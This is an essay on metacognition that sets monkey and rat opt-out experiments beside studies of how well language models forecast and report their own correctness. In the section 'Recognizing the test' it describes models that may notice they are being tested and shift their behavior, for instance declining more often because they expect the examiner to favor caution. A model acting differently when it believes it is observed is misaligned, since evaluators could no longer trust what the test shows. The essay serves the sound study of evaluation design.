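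An animal could still learn during the first session. On the size task, a session had 180 trials, 120 of them with the icon, and every trial ended with pellets or a timeout. To limit this learning, an experimenter could score only the first few trials, or defer the feedback, as Couchman and colleagues did in 2010.

### What else could transfer

Successful transfer is strong evidence against a response tied to particular stimuli, but several first-order mechanisms would also transfer. One is the response-strength model. Brown's monkeys learned each new discrimination before the icon appeared, and in the model this learning sets the strengths of the new answers. A constant tendency to decline could then outweigh the weak answers on the new task as it had on the old one, without the monkeys learning anything new about declining. Brown accepts that the cue might have been the probability of reward.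 Carruthers and Williams describe a monkey that declines because it expects neither answer to be rewarded, and it would also succeed on any task whose rewards it had learned.

The early failures are hard to explain with these accounts, because a flat tendency to decline should have worked on the brightness task immediately. They are just as hard to explain with a general sense of uncertainty. Either explanation could still hold if novelty temporarily made a guaranteed pellet more attractive.

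Response latency is a different problem. Animals tend to be slow on hard trials whatever the task, so a monkey that had learned to decline when it hesitated could use the same rule for sizes, dot patterns and faded memories. In Brown's first four transfers, the icon appeared together with the test, which gave the monkeys time to look at the options and hesitate before declining. The problem is at least as serious for the bets that Kornell and colleagues used. The monkey had already answered quickly or slowly by the time the icons appeared, so if it had learned to bet low after slow answers, it would have earned tokens on the memory task from the first trial.

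An experimenter can check for this statistically by comparing trials with equal latencies. If the monkey still bets high more often on its correct answers, latency cannot be the whole explanation. Brown instead removed the cue by making the monkeys choose before they saw the test. Declining still varied with difficulty, but the other two measures were not statistically significant (last row of the table). With only six monkeys and an unfamiliar order of events, this is too little evidence to say that hesitation explained the earlier successes.

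Another approach is to mix tasks so that no single set of stimuli dominates. Smith, Redford and colleagues did this in *Rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta) adaptively monitor uncertainty while multi-tasking*, to answer the criticism that animals with long training in one domain learn to avoid that domain's aversive stimuli. Subias and colleagues also recommend having animals switch tasks within a session, to see whether they apply one flexible strategy throughout. Mixing tasks makes stimulus-specific rules harder to use, but an animal could still use its own hesitation as a cue to opt out in every task.

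In *Rhesus monkeys metacognitively monitor memories of the order of events* (2018), Templer, Brown and Hampton later extended the opt-out response to memory for the order of events. They first returned the monkeys to the arc-length task and required the same 30-point difference there. This was sensible, because a monkey that has forgotten how to use the icon cannot transfer it. In this literature, then, "without retraining" means only that the monkeys get no training with the icon on the new task. They still get a good deal of practice with it on other tasks. Hampton (2019) writes that monkeys are "sometimes metacognitive", and the word "sometimes" is consistent with the transfer results.

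### What is new to a language model?

A monkey has to be taught what a thumbs-down icon means. A language model learns from text that contains quiz rules, exam advice, contestants who pass and people who write "I don't know", and this text also shows which questions people tend to pass on. The model may therefore have learned the rule, and much about when to apply it, before the experiment. So it is not surprising if a model succeeds immediately when a researcher offers it the word "pass" in a subject it has never seen paired with that word.

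Post-training can broaden the habit further, because developers can reward a model for admitting ignorance in medicine, history, programming and every other subject their questions cover. A researcher who later tests transfer from history to medicine may be testing two subjects in which the model has already been trained to admit ignorance and, unlike Brown, usually has no way to check.

*Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey by Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), lists as unsettled whether metacognitive skills are general or specific to a task. Some of the studies it describes find something like metacognition in language models, while others find models far from giving useful confidence judgments. One way to make progress is to train a skill on known tasks and measure how far the change spreads to new ones.

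### Training confidence and testing it elsewhere

Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, trained GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B to state a numerical confidence with each answer. To make the training examples, they sampled ten answers to each question and counted how often the most common one appeared. They calculated how often answers with that count were correct and trained the model to state roughly that figure. For example, if answers that appeared eight times in ten were right 60% of the time, the model would learn to state a confidence near 0.60.

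The training questions came from three sets: academic multiple-choice questions, school arithmetic problems and trivia. The team tested the models on fresh questions from these sets and on three new sets about common misconceptions, medicine and law. Their main measure was AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 means that every correct answer has higher confidence than every wrong one.

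For GPT-4.1-mini, training raised AUC by an average of 0.17 on fresh questions from the training sets and by 0.05 on the new subjects. The latter gain was similar across subjects:

| New subject | AUC before training | AUC after training |
|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Medicine | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Law | 0.58 | 0.63 |

Accuracy on the training subjects hardly changed, so the model had not simply learned more answers. Calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, fell for medicine and law but rose from 0.10 to 0.18 for misconceptions.

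Steyvers and colleagues also tested a different format, in which the model saw two questions and chose the one it was more likely to answer correctly. GPT-4.1-mini did no better at comparing questions after training on single ratings, and no better at rating single answers after training on comparisons. In both cases, measured performance fell slightly, by about 0.02. If training had given the model better access to one general signal of uncertainty, it should have improved at both tasks, because both can use that signal. Training on both formats together raised the AUC of single ratings on the new subjects by a further 0.03 for both models. It also helped GPT-4.1-mini with comparisons, but left Llama worse at them than training on comparisons alone did.

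The team concludes that the models learned the two formats as separate routines. This is evidence against a single sense of uncertainty that the models can use in both formats, and equally against a general skill of judging how hard a question looks, since either should help with both formats. The training seems mostly to have changed how the models turned the information they had into a particular kind of report.

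The gain of 0.05 on new subjects could still come from a general judgment of difficulty. Although the training targets came from the model's own answers, a reader who saw only the questions could probably have predicted many of those targets. Obscure names and long calculations tend to make answers inconsistent, in medicine as well as in trivia. The set on misconceptions is the most interesting exception, because its questions can look easy but have tempting wrong answers. AUC rose there too, but the set has been public since 2021 and may have been in the models' training data, so it is a weak test of whether the gain carries over to new questions.

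In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) try more directly to rule out judgments of difficulty and other shortcuts. They ask a model a trivia question in one prompt and, in a separate prompt, ask whether it knows the answer. If the model says it knows, it earns 2 points for a correct answer and none for a wrong one. If it says it doesn't know, it earns 1 point either way. Without any reward for correctness, a model could get full marks by always answering wrongly and always saying it didn't know.

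The team trains the model with an evolution strategy. In each of many generations, they make many copies of the model, each with small random changes to the weights, score every copy, and move the original weights toward those of the copies that scored well. This lets them score a copy on its behavior across separate prompts, which doesn't work well with the usual method of calculating how each weight should change.

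To measure the result, they use a statistic from signal-detection theory:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of correctly answered questions that the model claimed to know, and the false-alarm rate is the same share for wrongly answered questions. d′ is z(hit rate) minus z(false-alarm rate), where z turns a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, so d′ is zero when the two rates are equal. Training raised d′ in five open models, from a range of 0.04–0.64 to a range of 0.89–1.02. For the Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion weights, the published figures imply that the hit rate rose from 23% to 71% and the false-alarm rate from 15% to 31%.

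The statistic d′ corrects for a general tendency to say yes. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, claimed to know 96% of the answers and did know most of them, so its claims matched its performance 91% of the time. Its d′ was only 0.68, because it also claimed to know most of the answers it got wrong. But d′ does not correct for cues in the questions. Suppose that half the questions look easy and half look hard, and that a model gets 70% of the easy-looking ones right and 35% of the hard-looking ones. If it claims to know every easy-looking answer and no hard-looking one, its hit rate is 67%, its false-alarm rate is 32% and its d′ is 0.91. A model could therefore match the trained models' scores by judging only how hard each question looks.

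Park and colleagues trained only on English trivia and report that the improvement carried over to other question sets, other languages and a prompt that included "I don't know" among the possible replies. These results make it less likely that the improvement comes from a shortcut specific to one benchmark or wording. A general judgment of difficulty could still explain it, because a question about a minor medieval bishop looks obscure in any language.

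Their experiment with fictional facts goes further. They first taught a model a set of invented facts and then trained it on trivia as before. It became better at telling which of the invented facts it knew, without being trained to judge its knowledge of them. Knowing which topics are generally obscure would help little here, since these topics did not exist before the experiment. Still, some invented facts may be easier to learn than others, perhaps because they are simpler or more predictable, and a question can reveal this. The model might also answer "yes" because it recognizes an invented name, without checking whether it knows the fact. Comparing questions of equal apparent difficulty, some about facts the model had learned and some about facts withheld from it, would address the first problem more fully than the second.

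### A transfer test with misleading appearances

A stronger transfer test would make appearances point the wrong way. If a model has learned to decline questions that look hard, it should do badly in a subject where the hard-looking questions are the ones it can answer. Researchers could run such a test as follows:

1. Choose an opt-out symbol with no history, such as an invented word, and tell the model only that it is a permitted reply. Before training, check that the model's use of it has no relation to its errors.
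2. Train the model on one subject by reward, with one point for a correct answer, none for an error and half a point for the symbol. The instructions should not mention doubt, skipping or knowledge. Select the questions so that the model mostly fails long, technical ones and mostly succeeds on short, plain ones.
3. Prepare a second subject with these signs reversed. The technical questions might ask for textbook definitions of rare terms, and the plain ones for everyday facts about small towns. Forced tests before the symbol is introduced will show which questions the model can answer.
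4. Stop all training and put each question from the second subject in a fresh prompt, without worked examples or marks.

The last step replaces the analysis of a monkey's earliest trials. A monkey remembers earlier trials, so only its first few are free of learning about the new task. If a language model's weights are fixed and each question gets a fresh prompt, every question is a first trial, and the researcher can use thousands of them. If the questions have to share a conversation, or the system keeps notes between them, the researcher should count only the replies given before the first feedback.

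The two explanations then predict opposite results. Suppose the second subject has equal numbers of plain questions, which the model gets right 40% of the time, and technical ones, which it gets right 80% of the time. If the model had to answer every question, its accuracy would be 60%. A model that follows appearances might decline 70% of the technical questions and 10% of the plain ones, regardless of whether it knows the answers. Its accuracy on the questions it answers would fall to 50%. A model that tracks its own errors might decline 60% of the questions it would get wrong and 15% of those it would get right, and its accuracy would rise to 76%. A model that mixed the two strategies would score in between.

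The test also needs a third subject that keeps the original signs of difficulty, for comparison. Two of Brown's monkeys declined everything on the brightness task, and a model might do the same with the invented word, or never use it outside the training subject. In either case, results from the reversed subject couldn't show whether the model relies on cues. If the model uses the word correctly in the third subject but not in the reversed one, it was probably relying on the signs of difficulty.

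Success would not prove that a model had consulted its own knowledge, because researchers can reverse only the cues they have thought of. A model may have learned from its training text that language models do poorly on questions about small towns, and so use the symbol on those questions despite their plain wording. The test would then rule out length and vocabulary as cues, but not a broader skill of predicting which questions models fail. A system that used the symbol whenever no answer was strong would also succeed, because the strength of its answers would be no more misleading in the new subject than in the old one.

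An invented word does not guarantee an untrained response either. The model already has some tendency to write "I don't know", and reward may simply attach the new word to it. Success in the second subject would then show how broad that older habit was. The researcher could check this by measuring the probability of "I don't know" on the same questions, and by repeating the experiment on a version of the model without post-training. If the new word transfers only in the post-trained version, post-training probably explains much of the transfer.

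### Recognizing the test

The kind of test may be familiar to a language model even if the symbol and subject are new, because published accounts of opt-out experiments, including Natua's, are part of the text that models may learn from. A quiz that gives half a point for a strange word closely resembles those experiments, so a model that recognizes the resemblance could work out what the word is for without learning it from the rewards.

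Recent models sometimes say they suspect they are being tested. A model can say this without changing its behavior, but researchers cannot safely assume that it will treat a contrived quiz as an ordinary request.

A model that recognizes the test would know that it should decline doubtful questions, but it would still have to tell them from the rest. Accurate declining therefore needs an explanation either way. But recognition undermines the argument from novelty. When a monkey succeeds immediately on a new task, its success suggests that the response was already general, because the monkey had no other way to know what the icon was for. A model could know what the option to decline is for because it recognizes the format. It may also decline more often if it expects the examiner to favor caution, or look past a misleading appearance because it suspects a trick.

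Researchers can reduce these effects by placing the choice in ordinary work. A model filling in a long table from memory might have a code that sends an entry to a human clerk, much as in the Delegate Game. Asking the same questions in a table and in an obvious quiz would show how much the format matters. If the model declines the same entries both times, recognizing the test made little difference. If it declines accurately only in the quiz, the quiz probably prompted a rule that the model does not apply in ordinary work. Searching the model's written reasoning for mentions of a test would also help, though a model can recognize a test without writing that down.

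## Can the judgment be made before the test is seen?

An animal that decides whether to take a test while looking at it can use how the test looks, or its own hesitation, as a cue. In 2001 Hampton removed both cues by making two rhesus monkeys accept or decline a memory test before it appeared. Crystal (2019) writes in *Comparative Approaches to Metacognition* that the field came to regard this design as its gold standard, but Crystal no longer thinks metacognition is needed to explain the results.

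### Study, wait, decide

On each trial, a monkey studied a clip-art picture and waited. On two-thirds of trials, it then chose between taking a test to earn a peanut and receiving a less attractive pellet. The four test pictures appeared only if it took the test. On the remaining trials, it had to take the test. During training, Hampton had lengthened the delay until the monkeys scored between chance (25%) and 100%.

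Hampton used a new set of four pictures each day. All four soon became familiar, so only remembering the one shown most recently could help. The monkeys were more accurate on the tests they accepted than on those they had to take. The delay did not yet vary from trial to trial, so they could not have used its length to decide which tests to decline.

Hampton then gave the monkeys two new kinds of trial. When there was no picture to study, they declined the great majority of tests, and Foote (2010), in *Play It Again*, notes that they did so from the first session. When the delay varied from trial to trial, they declined more often after longer delays. For the monkey whose results Crystal and Foote reproduce, the advantage on chosen tests was largest after long delays. One monkey met Hampton's criteria in every condition, and the other in all but one.

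An animal that decides before it sees the test cannot be reacting to competition between responses, hesitation over the options or any cue in them. The monkeys also could not prepare a movement, because they did not know where on the screen the right picture would appear.

They differ in this last respect from the rats that Foote and Crystal tested in 2007 with an adapted version of the design. The rats also chose before the levers came out, but the lever for "short" was always the same one, so a rat that had heard a short noise could already be ready to press it. Hampton adds that the experiment used no new stimuli, so the rats could also have learned which noise lengths to avoid. Crystal recalls that the laboratory had planned a test with new stimuli before the response-strength model undermined the case for metacognition.

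In a 2008 experiment by Suda-King, orangutans chose, before the final stage of a test, whether to take it. Hampton doubts that this was a prospective judgment, because the test items were in plain view when the orangutans chose.

His own design also has a gap, which he describes as a narrow exception. A monkey may be attentive on some trials and inattentive on others, and it could recognize these states from its posture or general arousal. If it learned to decline whenever it was inattentive, it could avoid many tests it would have failed, and it wouldn't have to consult its memory to do so. The trials without a picture make this less likely, because an attentive monkey should have accepted those tests. The explanation works only if seeing the picture itself makes the monkey attentive.

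### Other animals, and a second look

Inman and Shettleworth's pigeons used the escape option adaptively when it appeared with the test but not when it appeared beforehand. In 2008, Sutton and Shettleworth ran a series of experiments that borrowed several features of Hampton's design, and reported the result in *Memory Without Awareness: Pigeons Do Not Show Metamemory in Delayed Matching to Sample*. The simplest first-order account does not predict this failure either, but Crystal warns against reading much into such failures, because new methods have changed settled opinions about other species.

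Morgan, Kornell and colleagues (2014) had two monkeys bet on their performance in a memory task, either before the test or after answering. The monkeys had already learned to bet after answering. When they had to bet before the test, one bet sensibly at once, and the other did so after the experimenters corrected a bias toward one of the responses. The main weakness of earlier betting experiments was that the bet could depend on how long the answer took. Placing the bet before the test rules this out, but the bet could still depend on the picture the monkey has just studied. Ferrigno and colleagues (2019) found that monkeys' confidence depends partly on salient perceptual features of the stimuli, which can mislead them as they mislead people.

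Judging in advance is also harder for people. Siedlecka, Paulewicz and Wierzchoń (2016), in *But I Was So Sure!*, gave volunteers anagrams and asked whether a suggested word was the solution. Confidence tracked accuracy in every condition, but more weakly when volunteers gave it before they responded, perhaps because they had less information. Similarly, a monkey that chooses before the test can use only what it still remembers, because it can't yet see whether one of the four pictures looks more recent than the rest. The weak results of Brown's last transfer test, where the choice also came first, are therefore poor evidence that hesitation explained the earlier successes.

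In *Brain activity, disruption and connectivity comparisons identify origins of human metacognition*, macaques judged in advance how well they would do with patterns of moving dots. The study concludes that these judgments depended on how well the animal could currently perform, which it seemed to assess trial by trial, and not simply on how uniformly the dots moved (their coherence). It also cautions that judgments about future performance may differ in kind from judgments about past answers.

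The most systematic attempt to exclude rivals is *Evaluation of Seven Hypotheses for Metamemory Performance in Rhesus Monkeys*, which Basile and colleagues published in 2015. Their monkeys could take a memory test immediately or first see the answer again. One of the seven hypotheses was that the monkeys monitored their memories, and the other six were alternatives:

- they had learned to react to their own behavior, such as hesitation
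- they had learned a fixed routine of responses
- they looked again because something unexpected had happened
- looking again won whenever no answer had much pull
- they searched by habit whenever they lacked food
- they kept the answer in their posture, for instance by staying turned toward the right place

Hampton describes early experiments by Hunter in which some animals "remembered" which door hid food by facing it throughout the delay.

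Basile and colleagues found no support for any of the six alternatives. The monkeys asked to see the answer when their memory was poor, whether by chance or because the experimenters had impaired it. The team concluded that monkeys can use the strength of a memory as a cue for seeking information, and that this is consistent with introspection.

### What a weak memory explains

That conclusion is close to Crystal and Foote's earlier alternative to metacognition, in which an animal declines a test when its memory trace has faded until it is weaker than a constant tendency to decline. Crystal argued again in 2019 that this account explains the results with new delays as well as those with missing pictures. He also cited an associative model by Le Pelley that reproduces the results of Hampton, of Foote and Crystal, and of others.

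Having the monkey choose before it sees the test does not answer this objection, because a memory can be weak before the test as well as during it. Basile and colleagues ruled out cues other than memory strength. Both sides can accept that monkeys respond to the strength of their memories. They disagree about whether that strength affects the choice directly, as a faint sound makes an animal less likely to turn its head, or the monkey represents its memory as weak.

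Critics of the alternative models have mostly looked for flaws in them. Crystal thinks this misses the purpose of the models, which is only to show that some mechanism without metacognition could produce the data. He prefers the approach of Basile and colleagues, who tested specific alternatives. Like Jozefowiez and colleagues, he also wants working models of metacognition itself, which would help researchers find experiments where the two kinds of model predict different results.

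Foote had already tried to design such an experiment, called "play it again". A rat classified a noise as short or long, as before, but instead of declining the test, it could sometimes choose to hear the noise again. On other trials it had to hear the noise again or had to answer immediately. Foote assumed that a rat is sometimes in a good state for the task and sometimes in a poor one. Suppose the two states are equally common, and that after a repeat the rat is right 80% of the time in the good state and 60% in the poor one. Forced repeats occur in both states, so accuracy after them averages 70%. If the rat chooses a repeat only when it knows it is in the poor state, accuracy after chosen repeats is 60%. A rat with metacognition should therefore do worse after chosen repeats than after forced ones.

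If Foote's rats responded only to their impression of the noise, hearing it again would give them a fresh impression, and why it was repeated would make no difference. For difficult noises, the rats showed the pattern that metacognition predicts, and a simulation suggested that a rival model could not explain it.

This is better evidence against the response-strength model than the chosen-forced advantage was, because the two explanations make different predictions. But Hampton's exception applies more strongly here. A drowsy rat might ask for a repeat because it has learned that repeats bring more reward when it feels drowsy, and Crystal and Foote say that detecting a physiological state does not count as metacognition. Hampton could test for this with trials that had no picture, but Foote's design has no equivalent.

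### What "before" means for a language model

Hampton's monkeys could decide before seeing the four options because the question was always which picture they had just seen, and they already either remembered it or had forgotten it. This design is hard to apply to a language model answering factual questions. What the model needs to know depends on the question, so hiding the question until after the decision removes nearly everything the model could use to decide.

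A model that has not seen the question can use only base rates, the proportions of questions of each kind that it tends to get right. Suppose it answers 90% of geography questions and 50% of cricket questions correctly, and faces equal numbers of each. If it knows only the subject, it can raise its accuracy from 70% to 90% by declining all the cricket questions, but anyone with its past scores could make the same choice for it. Within geography, it cannot pick out the questions it will fail, so its accuracy there stays at 90% whether or not it can decline questions.

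Models may not know very well even how often they succeed at a given kind of task. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) reports that when models rate their skill from a description of a task, their ratings are comparatively unreliable predictors of their performance. Performance varied widely between tasks built from the same dataset, so general expertise in a subject did not explain the differences.

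Showing the question creates the opposite problem, because the model may work out an answer internally before it writes "take" or "decline". Requiring the model to write its choice before its answer doesn't prevent this.

A reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it replies, could solve a whole task in its hidden reasoning before forecasting whether it will succeed. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) therefore set the reasoning budget to zero when they asked for forecasts on short programming tasks. The forecast then comes before any written attempt, but people may seldom use the model in this condition.

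Written reasoning also brings back the behavioral cue that a prospective judgment was meant to remove. If a model writes three different answers and several corrections, it can read them before deciding whether to answer, and so can anyone else with the text. Declining after a long and confused draft is like a dolphin declining after wavering between the paddles. The cue can also be misleading. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, found that a model's reasoning on competition mathematics was longer for problems that people find harder, even when the model reliably solved them. A model that treated long reasoning as a sign of likely failure would decline many problems it could solve.

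The delay has no simple equivalent in language models either. A monkey's memory of a picture fades over time, but a passage in a model's prompt stays available at every step. If the researcher deletes the passage, the model usually keeps no trace of it, and the trial is then like one in which the monkey saw no picture. Models overlook things in very long prompts, which is perhaps the nearest thing to forgetting, but the text is still available when they do. A few researchers have asked GPT models to predict their own later memory performance, as psychologists ask students to do. The survey by Liu and colleagues reports that the models largely failed, and that nobody knows whether newer ones would do better.

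### Forecasts from the question alone

Researchers have mostly let the model see the question and asked for a forecast before it writes an answer. An early example is *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), by Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. They had a model answer each trivia question 30 times and recorded the share of correct answers. They then added an extra output to the model and trained that output to predict the share from the question. They called the prediction P(IK), for the probability that "I know".

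For the largest model tested, which had 52 billion parameters, P(IK) separated new trivia questions the model mostly knew from the rest with an AUC of 0.86. When the model was trained on trivia alone, the AUC was 0.93 for arithmetic but only 0.69 for writing short Python functions and 0.62 for mathematical word problems.

The team recognized that P(IK) might simply measure how hard a question is for any model. They therefore compared two models of the same design that had learned from different collections of text, and looked at the trivia questions that only one of them got right:

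| | Questions only model A got right | Questions only model B got right |
|---|---|---|
| Model A's average P(IK) | 0.46 | 0.41 |
| Model B's average P(IK) | 0.41 | 0.48 |

Each model gave higher scores to the questions it could answer, but only by about 6 percentage points. Training each model to predict the other's successes gave mixed results. B predicted its own successes better than A did (AUC 0.87 against 0.85), but A and B predicted A's successes equally well. P(IK) evidently contained some information specific to the model, but not much on these questions.

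Another of their tests resembles Hampton's trials without a picture. Asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, the model gave a P(IK) of 18%. With an encyclopedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame in the prompt, P(IK) rose to 78%, although the training had not included such articles. The model was not simply reacting to extra text, since hints taken from other problems lowered P(IK) on mathematical problems. Hints that led to a wrong answer did partly mislead it. But the article was still in the prompt when the model gave its P(IK), and a person who knew nothing about rodeo could also see that it contained the answer, whereas the monkeys had to decide after the picture was gone.

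More recently, researchers have asked models for forecasts in words and checked them against the models' later performance. Barkan and colleagues tested Llama, GPT and Claude models on 1,140 Python tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most did better than chance at ranking the tasks by how likely they were to succeed. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this ranking, except within the Claude family.

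The same team then turned the forecast into an opt-out test. A model received nine job offers in a row, each for one programming task. It gained a dollar if it accepted and succeeded, lost a dollar if it accepted and failed, and gained nothing if it declined. The team chose the tasks so that each model could do half of them. Accepting every offer or accepting at random would therefore earn nothing on average, while a perfect forecaster would earn 50 cents per offer.

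As Claude Sonnet 3.5 saw the results of earlier jobs, it accepted fewer offers, about half by the fifth one, and its profits rose. It got no better at telling which tasks it could do, but being more cautious let it profit from the ranking of the tasks it already had. GPT-4.1 saw the same kind of record and kept accepting too many offers. All the models made roughly the decisions that their stated chances of success would justify, so the poor decisions came from poor forecasts. The comparisons were only with actual success and with chance, so they leave open whether the models assessed themselves or recognized tasks that look hard.

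*Blind Spots* (2026) applies the method to longer tasks that a model carries out by typing commands at a computer terminal. The models forecast their success from the task description before acting. All were overconfident on both sets of tasks. GLM-5.2, the best calibrated, overestimated its success rate by 13 and 15 percentage points, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B by 38 and 41. Every model lowered its forecast on the harder set, but by less than its success rate fell. Again, the study compared the forecasts only with actual success.

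Such jobs come closer to Hampton's order in one respect: part of the test is hidden at first, because the model has no access to the computer's output until it has typed something. If a forecast drew on the model's progress, it should improve as more of the test was revealed. Barkan and colleagues checked this on 500 software repair tasks by asking for a new forecast after each action. Only four of the ten models could tell success from failure significantly better after finishing than at the first step, and all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked.

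A model that makes forecasts during a job can score well without any foresight if its forecasts are pooled across all steps and tasks. It could lower its confidence on tasks that look difficult or, if long attempts tend to fail, as the number of steps grows. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) therefore defines separate measures for foresight and for these two influences.

### Forecasts from internal activity

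A model may have information about whether it will answer correctly that it doesn't express in its written forecasts. Researchers look for this information with a linear probe, a formula that takes a weighted sum of the numbers inside the model. They record these numbers after the model has read the question but before it writes anything, then choose the weights that best predict whether its answer will be right.

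In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained such probes on trivia for six open models, then tested the probes on other subjects. On questions about cities, famous people and Olympic medals, the probes predicted success better than the models' stated confidence did, and better than outside predictors that had only the question. On trivia, the probes did not beat the outside predictors. No method worked well on mathematical word problems. Some models wrote "I don't know" unprompted, and they tended to do so on questions where the probe predicted failure.

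A language model processes text through a series of layers. Activity in the early layers predicted success poorly, and the prediction stopped improving around the middle of the model. The useful information may appear as the model retrieves an answer, in which case the probe would not be measuring a judgment made beforehand. The probe's failure on word problems fits this explanation, since those usually take several written steps. That failure isn't conclusive, though, because the team had trained the probe on trivia, and probes that other researchers trained on mathematics have done better.

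Lugoloobi and colleagues trained probes of this kind on GPT-OSS-20B and varied how long it could reason, using its low, medium and high reasoning settings. The table gives the AUC for predicting whether the most common of five answers to a math problem would be right.

| Reasoning | Model's accuracy | Linear probe | Words in the problem | Length of the problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 87% | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
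| Medium | 91% | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| High | 92% | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.46 |

The probe predicted better than the problem's words or length at every setting, but it got worse as the model reasoned more. This would make sense if an advance forecast depends on the work already done by the end of the question, because a model that works out more in writing has done less of the work by then. However, a more flexible probe reached 0.76 at the high setting, so some of the information may still be present in a form that a weighted sum cannot extract.

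On a separate set of competition problems, for which difficulty for human students was also known, probes recovered that difficulty much more accurately than the model's own success rate (rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87, against 0.40 to 0.64). The models thus contain a good estimate of how hard a problem is for people, which a forecast could use without any self-assessment. But the probe for the model's success predicted its failures better than human difficulty did, so the two kinds of information differ.

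How much these results show depends heavily on what the probe is compared with. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports that a probe reached an AUC of 0.88 on 444 programming tasks, compared with 0.66 for prompt length. The gap shows that the probe used more than length, but it could have used other signs of a hard task rather than information private to the model. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) concludes that the model's own awareness contributes much less to predicting false answers after controlling for cues in the question.

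Even a perfect probe would show only that the information is present in the model, not that the model uses it to make decisions. The researcher chooses the probe's weights using the model's graded answers, which the model itself does not have. To connect this work with Hampton's, the model must make a decision before it sees the question, when the relevant memory is already either present or missing.

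### Planting the memory

One could recreate that situation by putting the memory in the weights instead of the prompt. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a chosen set of texts, can teach a model facts that nobody has ever written down. The researcher would then know what the model had studied, how often, and what it could not have learned. Park and colleagues taught models invented facts in this way, but their models judged whether they knew an answer with the question in front of them. A closer analogue of Hampton's experiment would go as follows:

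1. Invent several thousand people and give each one six facts, such as a birthplace, a profession and a favorite instrument. Assign the names to groups at random, so that nothing about a name reveals which group it is in.
2. Fine-tune the model on short texts about these people. Some people appear once, others 4, 20 or 100 times, in different wording. The number of appearances does the work of the delay, since it makes the memory stronger or weaker. As Hampton did with the delay, adjust the numbers until accuracy falls between chance and perfection.
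3. Leave some people out of the training altogether. Their names are the trials without a picture.
4. In a fresh prompt, give only a name, say Torvald Ennick, and explain that a question about one of six kinds of fact will follow. State what a correct answer, an error and a declined test are worth. Accept only "take" or "decline", with no written reasoning.
5. Once the model has decided, reveal the question.

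The model cannot work out the answer to a question it hasn't seen, although it may recall everything it has learned about Ennick. That would be acceptable, because Hampton's monkeys could also recall the picture before they chose. The design prevents the model from basing its judgment on the wording of the question, the apparent difficulty of the particular fact, or signs of hesitation in a draft answer.

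The language model version of this test has an advantage over Hampton's original with monkeys. When a monkey declines a test, researchers can't see what it would have answered, which is why Hampton needed forced trials. With a model, a researcher can ask all six questions about every person in separate prompts, using the same weights, and find out exactly which of the declined tests it would have failed. The most informative comparison is between people who appeared equally often in training, because the model will have retained more about some of them than others and can't work out which from the number of appearances.

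But a name may be familiar to the model even if the model has learned nothing useful about the person. In the basic design, the model has learned the most about the people whose names are most familiar, so the rule "take the test if the name is familiar" would work very well. To separate familiarity from knowledge, the researcher could add people whose names appear just as often, but in texts that mention none of the six facts. Suppose the three groups below are equally large.

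| Group | Appearances in training | Accuracy if the model must answer | A model that follows familiarity | A model that follows what it knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts taught | 20 | 80% | takes the test | takes the test |
| Name only | 20 | 5% | takes the test | declines |
| Never mentioned | 0 | 5% | declines | declines |

Without the middle group, both models would take the same tests and score 80% on them. With it, the model that follows familiarity scores about 43% on the tests it takes, still above the 30% it would score if it had to take every test. An overall advantage on chosen tests over forced ones would therefore not be enough to tell the models apart. The researcher has to compare the first two groups directly.

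Matching the number of appearances doesn't remove familiarity completely. The model may associate names from short biographies with a different kind of text than names from guest lists, and it could choose to take tests on the biographical names without recalling any facts. Writing the uninformative texts as biographies too, with the six facts left out, would weaken this cue. Some names may also be easier to learn than others. The researcher can fine-tune several copies of the model and move each name to a different group in each copy, so that an easily learned name doesn't always belong to someone the model knows about.

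Fine-tuning might also make the model more willing to answer in general, since it trains the model to produce statements about invented people. Tests on names that were never mentioned can check for this. If the model takes most of these tests, it has not learned to use the option to decline, and its choices in the other groups are hard to interpret.

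## Does opting out survive when feedback is delayed and shuffled?

Hampton's monkeys had to choose before they saw the test, but they found out the result of each choice immediately. They could therefore have learned which situations tended to turn out badly, as Natua could have. Delayed and shuffled feedback is meant to prevent this by showing the animal its results only after a block of trials, and out of order.

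### Four trials, then the results

In *Dissociating uncertainty responses and reinforcement signals*, Smith, Redford and colleagues (2006) tried the method on human volunteers and two rhesus monkeys. On each trial, a monkey saw a box of randomly placed lit pixels and used a joystick to move a cursor to "S" for sparse or "D" for dense. It could also move the cursor down to a question mark, which ended the trial and earned no food. After each block of four trials, the monkey received food for all its correct answers, then a 20-second timeout with a buzzer for each error.

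The monkeys first practiced with single-trial blocks, which amounts to immediate feedback. The important data came later, from new ranges of density. In each, the one monkey that succeeded had immediate feedback for a short time on the sparsest and densest displays. He saw the difficult middle displays only in blocks of four, so he could not have learned to avoid them from timeouts that directly followed them.

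The volunteers and one monkey declined the difficult trials, but the other monkey did not use the question mark adaptively. This shows that at least one monkey can do this, but we don't know how common the ability is.

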